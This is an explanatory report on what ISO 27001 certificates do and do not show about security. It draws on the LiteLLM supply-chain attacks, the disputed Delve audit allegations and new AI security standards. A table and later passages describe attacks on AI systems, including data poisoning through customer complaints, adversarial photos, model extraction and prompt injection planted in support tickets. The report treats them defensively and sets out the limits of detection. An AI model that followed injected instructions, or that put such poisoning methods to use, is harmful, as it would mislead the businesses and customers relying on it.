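LiteLLM's website described the company as ISO 27001 certified when attackers published the two malicious releases of March 2026. An ISO 27001 certificate means that an outside auditor examined an organisation's management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. The auditor does not certify that the organisation's software is secure or that nobody will break in.

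### What the auditor checks

The auditor usually starts with the documents, including the scope, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, then interviews staff and checks samples of records to see whether people do what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year between full audits.

Sampling finds widespread faults more easily than isolated ones. Suppose the retailer lists 400 credentials, including eight (2%) that staff should have cancelled but did not. An auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the eight (1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40). If staff missed only one, the chance is 25 in 400, or about 6%. The attacker who entered LiteLLM's systems in October needed only one master key that nobody had revoked, as Jensen and Wang explained.

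A good auditor therefore also asks how staff handle a leaked key. In one conversation, the auditor can learn whether anyone is responsible for checking that the old key has stopped working, without having to find the key. But auditors draw samples from lists that the organisation supplies. The forgotten retrieval index is not in the retailer's inventory, so an auditor who samples from that inventory will never pick it, however large the sample.

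The auditor also has limited grounds to object to a poor choice, such as keeping logs for only a week, if the retailer's risk assessment consistently supports it.

### What falls inside the scope

The scope statement lists the services, sites and activities the certificate covers, but companies often publish only the fact that they are certified. Langfuse, for example, makes software that records and analyses what AI applications do. Its *ISO 27001 Compliance* page states that Langfuse Cloud, the hosted service, is certified and that customers on the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans can request the certificate. If the retailer ran Langfuse's software on its own server instead, it would have to secure that copy itself.

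According to TechInformed, LiteLLM's enterprise page made the broader statement that the company was certified. Another page offered enterprise customers the ISO 27001 report on request. Visitors could not tell from these statements whether the certificate covered the release process for the free Python package. LiteLLM said that the March attack did not affect its hosted service, so a certificate for that service alone could have been accurate while the free package contained malware.

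Neither company's public statement mentions training systems or model weights. Neither company mainly sells models, so this may not matter much to their customers, but it would matter a great deal at a model developer. The retailer could describe its own scope in several ways, with very different results:

| Scope statement | Live chat | Fine-tuning cluster | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation of the customer support chat" | Inside | Probably outside | The copy on the model server is inside; checkpoints are probably outside |
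| "Development, training and operation of the customer support chat" | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| "Online shop and payment services" | Unclear | Probably outside | Unclear |

All three would let the retailer put "ISO 27001 certified" on its website. Even with a narrow scope, Clause 4 requires the retailer to take account of its dependencies on others. If training is outside the scope, the auditor should still ask how the chat team knows it has received the right weights.

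When the retailer assesses a supplier, it should ask for the scope statement and the Statement of Applicability, and check that the product it is buying appears in them. It should also check the certificate's dates and whether a national accreditation body oversees the firm that issued it.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits. Two students who left MIT founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million. In January 2026, one of the founders said it had more than 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

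In March 2026, a customer writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver accused Delve of producing fake evidence for audits. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, described a platform that supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, three invented security incidents and the same ten risks for every customer. The public security page for DeepDelver's company listed a penetration test and data recovery exercises that the company had never carried out. Delve had filled in the page before the company did any work.

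DeepDelver also alleged that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions before the auditors had reviewed anything, and that the audit firms approved them without proper checks. These wider claims rest partly on a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports.

Most of the article concerns SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess a company's controls for security and related matters. A Type 2 report covers how the controls worked over a period. DeepDelver wrote that ISO 27001 would need separate treatment, so the article offers less evidence about certificates like LiteLLM's. But a company that used ten ready-made risks for ISO 27001 without considering its own systems would not have met Clause 6.

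Delve denied the allegations and said that it does not fake evidence. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* said that the company collects information from customers, gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft report for customers to edit. Delve said that licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report, and that independent firms issue its customers' ISO 27001 certificates.

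The two accounts agree that customers received ready-made material and that a draft report existed before the audit was complete, but they differ on what people did next. A template for board minutes is harmless if the board meets and someone records its decisions, but the minutes are false evidence if the customer accepts the template without holding a meeting. The customer would then share responsibility, and DeepDelver admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them. Similarly, a draft report does little harm if the auditor tests every statement in it, but the audit is worthless if the auditor only signs it.

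Delve later denied the accusations but also made changes. In *Delve Sets the Record Straight on Anonymous Attacks*, chief executive Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, stopped automation that interacted with audits, and offered customers free new audits and penetration tests. On 3 April, its founders called the accusations a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and selective screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). By then, the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways".

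No court or regulator is publicly known to have ruled on the dispute, so the allegations remain unproven. A customer can make some progress without a ruling. In *Our response to the Delve compliance report*, Scape said that its controls existed whether or not Delve had verified them properly, and that it was arranging a new independent review. One of the audit firms that DeepDelver criticised was carrying out Scape's current audit, and Scape noted that this firm had passed through the US accountancy institute's peer review system.

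### LiteLLM's new audit

Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification, according to a TechCrunch report cited by TechInformed. On 30 March, six days after the malicious releases, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would seek recertification for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. The announcement did not mention Delve. Like Delve, Vanta sells compliance software, so LiteLLM also had to find independent auditors.

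LiteLLM later announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had validated the new report and that this completed the recertification. The notice did not name the auditor or mention ISO 27001. LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security*, a page for customers' security teams, lists only SOC 2 Type II under audits and certifications. LiteLLM may have obtained a new ISO 27001 certificate without announcing it, but a customer should not assume so.

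### Whether a sound audit would have prevented the attack

A better audit might not have stopped the March attack, even if DeepDelver is right about Delve. The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, the vulnerability scanner it used in its builds. To stop them, the auditor would have had to notice the weakness in those builds, and LiteLLM would have had to fix it by 19 March, when the malicious version of Trivy appeared.

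An auditor could have noticed that LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner beside its publishing credentials, which raises questions under controls 8.2 and 5.21. TechInformed points out that in a SOC 2 audit, the accountant can report poor vendor management under criterion CC9.2. But a team may not think of a free scanner as a vendor, and an auditor who works from the team's vendor list would then miss Trivy too. ISO 27001 also does not require pinned software versions, so the auditor might have accepted LiteLLM's use of an unpinned version if the company's risk assessment had considered the danger.

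LiteLLM had its new SOC 2 report by the time of the October attack, and nobody has publicly challenged the auditor's work, but an attacker still took over its release process. The recent audit was therefore not enough to prevent the attack, though the case does not show that the audit was useless. The auditor may have examined a period that ended before the key leaked in May, or a scope that excluded the experimental Agent Platform. The audit may also have led LiteLLM to fix other weaknesses that attackers would have used.

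The retailer should therefore treat doubts about an audit separately from doubts about a supplier's security. If it learns that a supplier's auditor signed reports without checking them, it has less reason to trust the supplier's controls, but those controls may still be in place. It can ask for direct evidence, such as a demonstration that an old key no longer works.

### Evidence that controls and certificates reduce incidents

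IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2025 reports that 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. Of the 600 breached organisations studied, about 13%, or 78, reported a breach involving an AI model or application, so the 97% represents about 76 organisations.

The 97% figure cannot show that missing controls caused the breaches, because it includes no comparison with organisations that had no AI-related breach. The table assumes that none of the other 522 organisations had one, and shows what would follow if 97% of them also lacked the controls or if only half did.

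| | 97% of the others lacked controls | 50% of the others lacked controls |
|---|---|---|
| AI breaches among organisations without controls | 76 of 582 (13%) | 76 of 337 (23%) |
| AI breaches among organisations with controls | 2 of 18 (11%) | 2 of 263 (0.8%) |

The controls make almost no difference in the middle column, but in the right-hand column organisations without them are about 30 times as likely to have an AI-related breach, even though IBM's 97% is the same in both. Even a full comparison within the study would leave out organisations that had no breach of any kind. Hindsight could also affect the answers, since an organisation that has just had a breach is more likely to decide that its controls were not "proper".

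The evidence is better for some individual controls. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) examined business accounts and estimated that requiring a second login factor reduced the risk of compromise by about 99%. The second factor was not randomly assigned, so more careful customers may account for part of the difference, though probably not most of it, given its size. The result concerns logins, so it would not apply to the stolen token in LiteLLM's October attack, which worked without a second factor.

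The evidence for certificates is weaker. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that requires five basic technical measures, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. This at least compares two groups, but companies that volunteer for certification may already be more careful than others. The result also may not apply to ISO 27001, which lets each organisation choose its own measures.

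A stronger study would follow similar companies before and after some of them became certified. It would also count incidents without relying on the companies' own detection. A company that starts logging properly for its audit may discover break-ins it would previously have missed, and certification would then appear to increase incidents.

For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies used AI in their main business. Ten described having to place blind faith in other companies' compliance. Two, both in IT infrastructure or security, said auditors face financial pressure to sign off. Three thought ISO standards were no longer sufficient and wanted real-time technical assessments instead. These are the opinions of people recruited through the researchers' professional networks, so they cannot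 show how often auditors give in to pressure or whether certified companies have fewer incidents.

### Threats that the general controls do not name

Even a perfect audit of the 93 controls could miss attacks on the model itself. Annex A doesn't name any of the following threats, though several of its controls limit the damage.

| Threat | Example at the retailer | What the general controls do | What remains |
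|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Fraudsters send false complaints, which staff later use for training | 8.3 and 8.32 stop strangers from editing the labels | Any customer may send a complaint |
| Inputs crafted to mislead a model | A photo of an intact table, altered slightly so that the model detects damage | 8.28 calls for code that rejects malformed files | The photo is a valid file |
| Extraction | Someone recovers training text or copies the model's behaviour by asking questions | 8.3 restricts who may ask | Each question is allowed |
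| Prompt injection | A ticket contains instructions for the staff assistant | 8.2 and 8.3 limit what the assistant can reach | The model may still follow the instructions |

In all four cases, the attacker can use a channel that the retailer deliberately opened. Access restriction determines who may send a complaint or a photo, but not what the model learns from it or how the model responds.

Ordinary review does not help much with poisoning either. Suppose fraudsters get 200 false complaints into a training set of 50,000 tickets, which is 0.4%. A reviewer who reads 100 tickets at random has about a one in three chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33), and a single false complaint looks like a real one. The retailer would do better to look for patterns across tickets, such as 200 complaints in one week about the same chair from newly opened accounts. It could also train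 the model with and without the suspicious tickets and compare the refunds each version recommends.

The risk assessment under Clause 6 should cover these threats too, but teams are unlikely to include data poisoning, and auditors are unlikely to ask about it, if they have never heard of it.

### What the AI standards and guidelines add

#### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026, addresses this difficulty most directly. It covers at least a dozen types of attack on AI systems, including data and model poisoning, misleading inputs, model theft and prompt injection. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* reports that the standard spends about a page on each attack, explaining what it is, what harm it can do, and how to detect and reduce it. One annex maps the attacks to the stages of an AI system's life and to the assets they affect. The retailer could compare that annex with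 its own inventory to see which attacks apply to its tickets, weights and index.

The standard is guidance, so the retailer cannot get a certificate for following it. ISO27001security criticises it for concentrating on deliberate attacks from outside and largely ignoring accidents, design faults and insiders. The labelling contractor's mistake over mattress refunds affected the model much as deliberate poisoning would have. The retailer should therefore check whether an honest mistake could produce the same result as each attack in the standard.

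#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out requirements for managing AI in general, including its effects on people. The standard's Annex A has 38 controls under nine objectives (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). Another annex lists sources of AI risk, such as model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes. If a system's potential impact is high, organisations also have to assess how it could affect individuals and society. For example, the retailer would have to ask whether its chat treats customers who write poor English less favourably, even if no attacker is involved.

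The standard has the same clause structure as ISO 27001, so the retailer could use one set of internal audits and management reviews for both. Auditors can certify an organisation against it, but the certificate has limits similar to those of an ISO 27001 certificate. As Dhiman notes, it covers the organisation's processes, not a specific system, so it does not show that the chat resists prompt injection.

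#### ETSI EN 304 223

The European standards body ETSI announced EN 304 223 in January 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems and is based on a voluntary UK government code. Its 13 principles cover five stages, from secure design to end of life, and it assigns separate duties to developers, system operators and those who control the data.

This is closer to a list of engineering tasks than the ISO standards are. It covers keeping an inventory of AI assets, documenting where training data came from, publishing hashes of released model files, limiting how fast outsiders can query a model, and testing a major update as if it were a new model. It also covers disposing of data and models safely. A team can easily forget to do this when it replaces a model and leaves the old weights on a test server.

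#### NIST's control overlays

NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI through sets of adjustments called overlays. In January, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of the first overlay, which covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. Later overlays will cover generative AI, agents and AI developers.

The outline assumes that an organisation already has NIST's ordinary controls for moderate-impact systems in place, and covers only what AI changes. For least privilege, it tells organisations to identify the minimum rights that users, services, models and pipelines need. It also advises them to consider giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring programs their own identities, and restricting each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The retailer's access matrix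 follows the same approach.

ISO 27001 leaves the details of vulnerability scanning to the organisation. The outline recommends scanning when a system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. The scans should cover machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries and model files. If the retailer fine-tunes a new version every month, it would therefore scan at least monthly, whatever its usual schedule.

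Some of the outline's other suggestions apply less well to a chat. It recommends checking inputs for system commands, as developers do to stop attackers from inserting database commands into a web form. That is sensible for a system that receives sensor readings, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary polite sentence, so a filter that looks for commands could easily miss it.

NIST planned to publish the first full drafts of its overlays by the end of June 2026 and to complete the series in 2027. In October, its project page still had only the outline of the predictive AI overlay, so the work appears to be behind schedule.

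On 20 October 2026, NIST also renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September directing US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The five planned use cases still include ordinary assistants and predictive systems. NIST has not changed its earlier documents, so anyone searching for the guidance will need both names.

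### Extending existing controls or writing separate ones

There is a good case for extending existing controls, as NIST's overlays do. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, compared what AI systems need with the German government's detailed security catalogue, which is compatible with ISO 27001. The catalogue's modules on data protection, backups, cloud services and outsourcing already covered much of what AI systems need. Pötsch proposed adding four modules, on AI governance, data, models and platforms, within the same certification scheme.

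Extending the controls also avoids duplicate work. Dhiman warns that companies often treat AI standards as separate projects, each with its own inventory, risk register and monitoring reports. At the retailer, the security team might record the weights as a file to protect while the AI team records them as a model to evaluate, and both might miss that a contractor can overwrite them. Most of the incidents involving Moltbook, LiteLLM and Ray users began with ordinary failures, such as an open database or a key that nobody revoked. A separate AI standard could distract a small team from fixing such failures first.

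Supporters of separate controls can point out that people tend to check what is on the list. If prompt injection is only implied by a general control on secure coding, a company can mark that control as implemented after reviewing only its Python code, and the auditor may agree. If prompt injection had its own control, the company would have to address it explicitly. Eleven of the 15 people interviewed by McCormack and colleagues complained of a lack of AI-specific standards, although ISO/IEC 27090 and ETSI's standard have appeared since. NIST has also left room for separate controls by asking for suggestions of controls missing from its catalogue.

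Much of the disagreement is about how to organise the list. The retailer can get most of the benefit of both approaches by keeping one inventory, one risk register and one Statement of Applicability, using the existing controls where they fit, and adding its own named controls for the four threats in the table.

Each added control should be specific enough to test. "Protect the chat against prompt injection" is too vague, because nobody could say when the retailer had done it. A better version would say that the payments system checks the delivery record, and would require staff to test that check every week with 20 false requests and keep the results. An auditor could then pick three weeks at random, read the results and ask to see the test run again.
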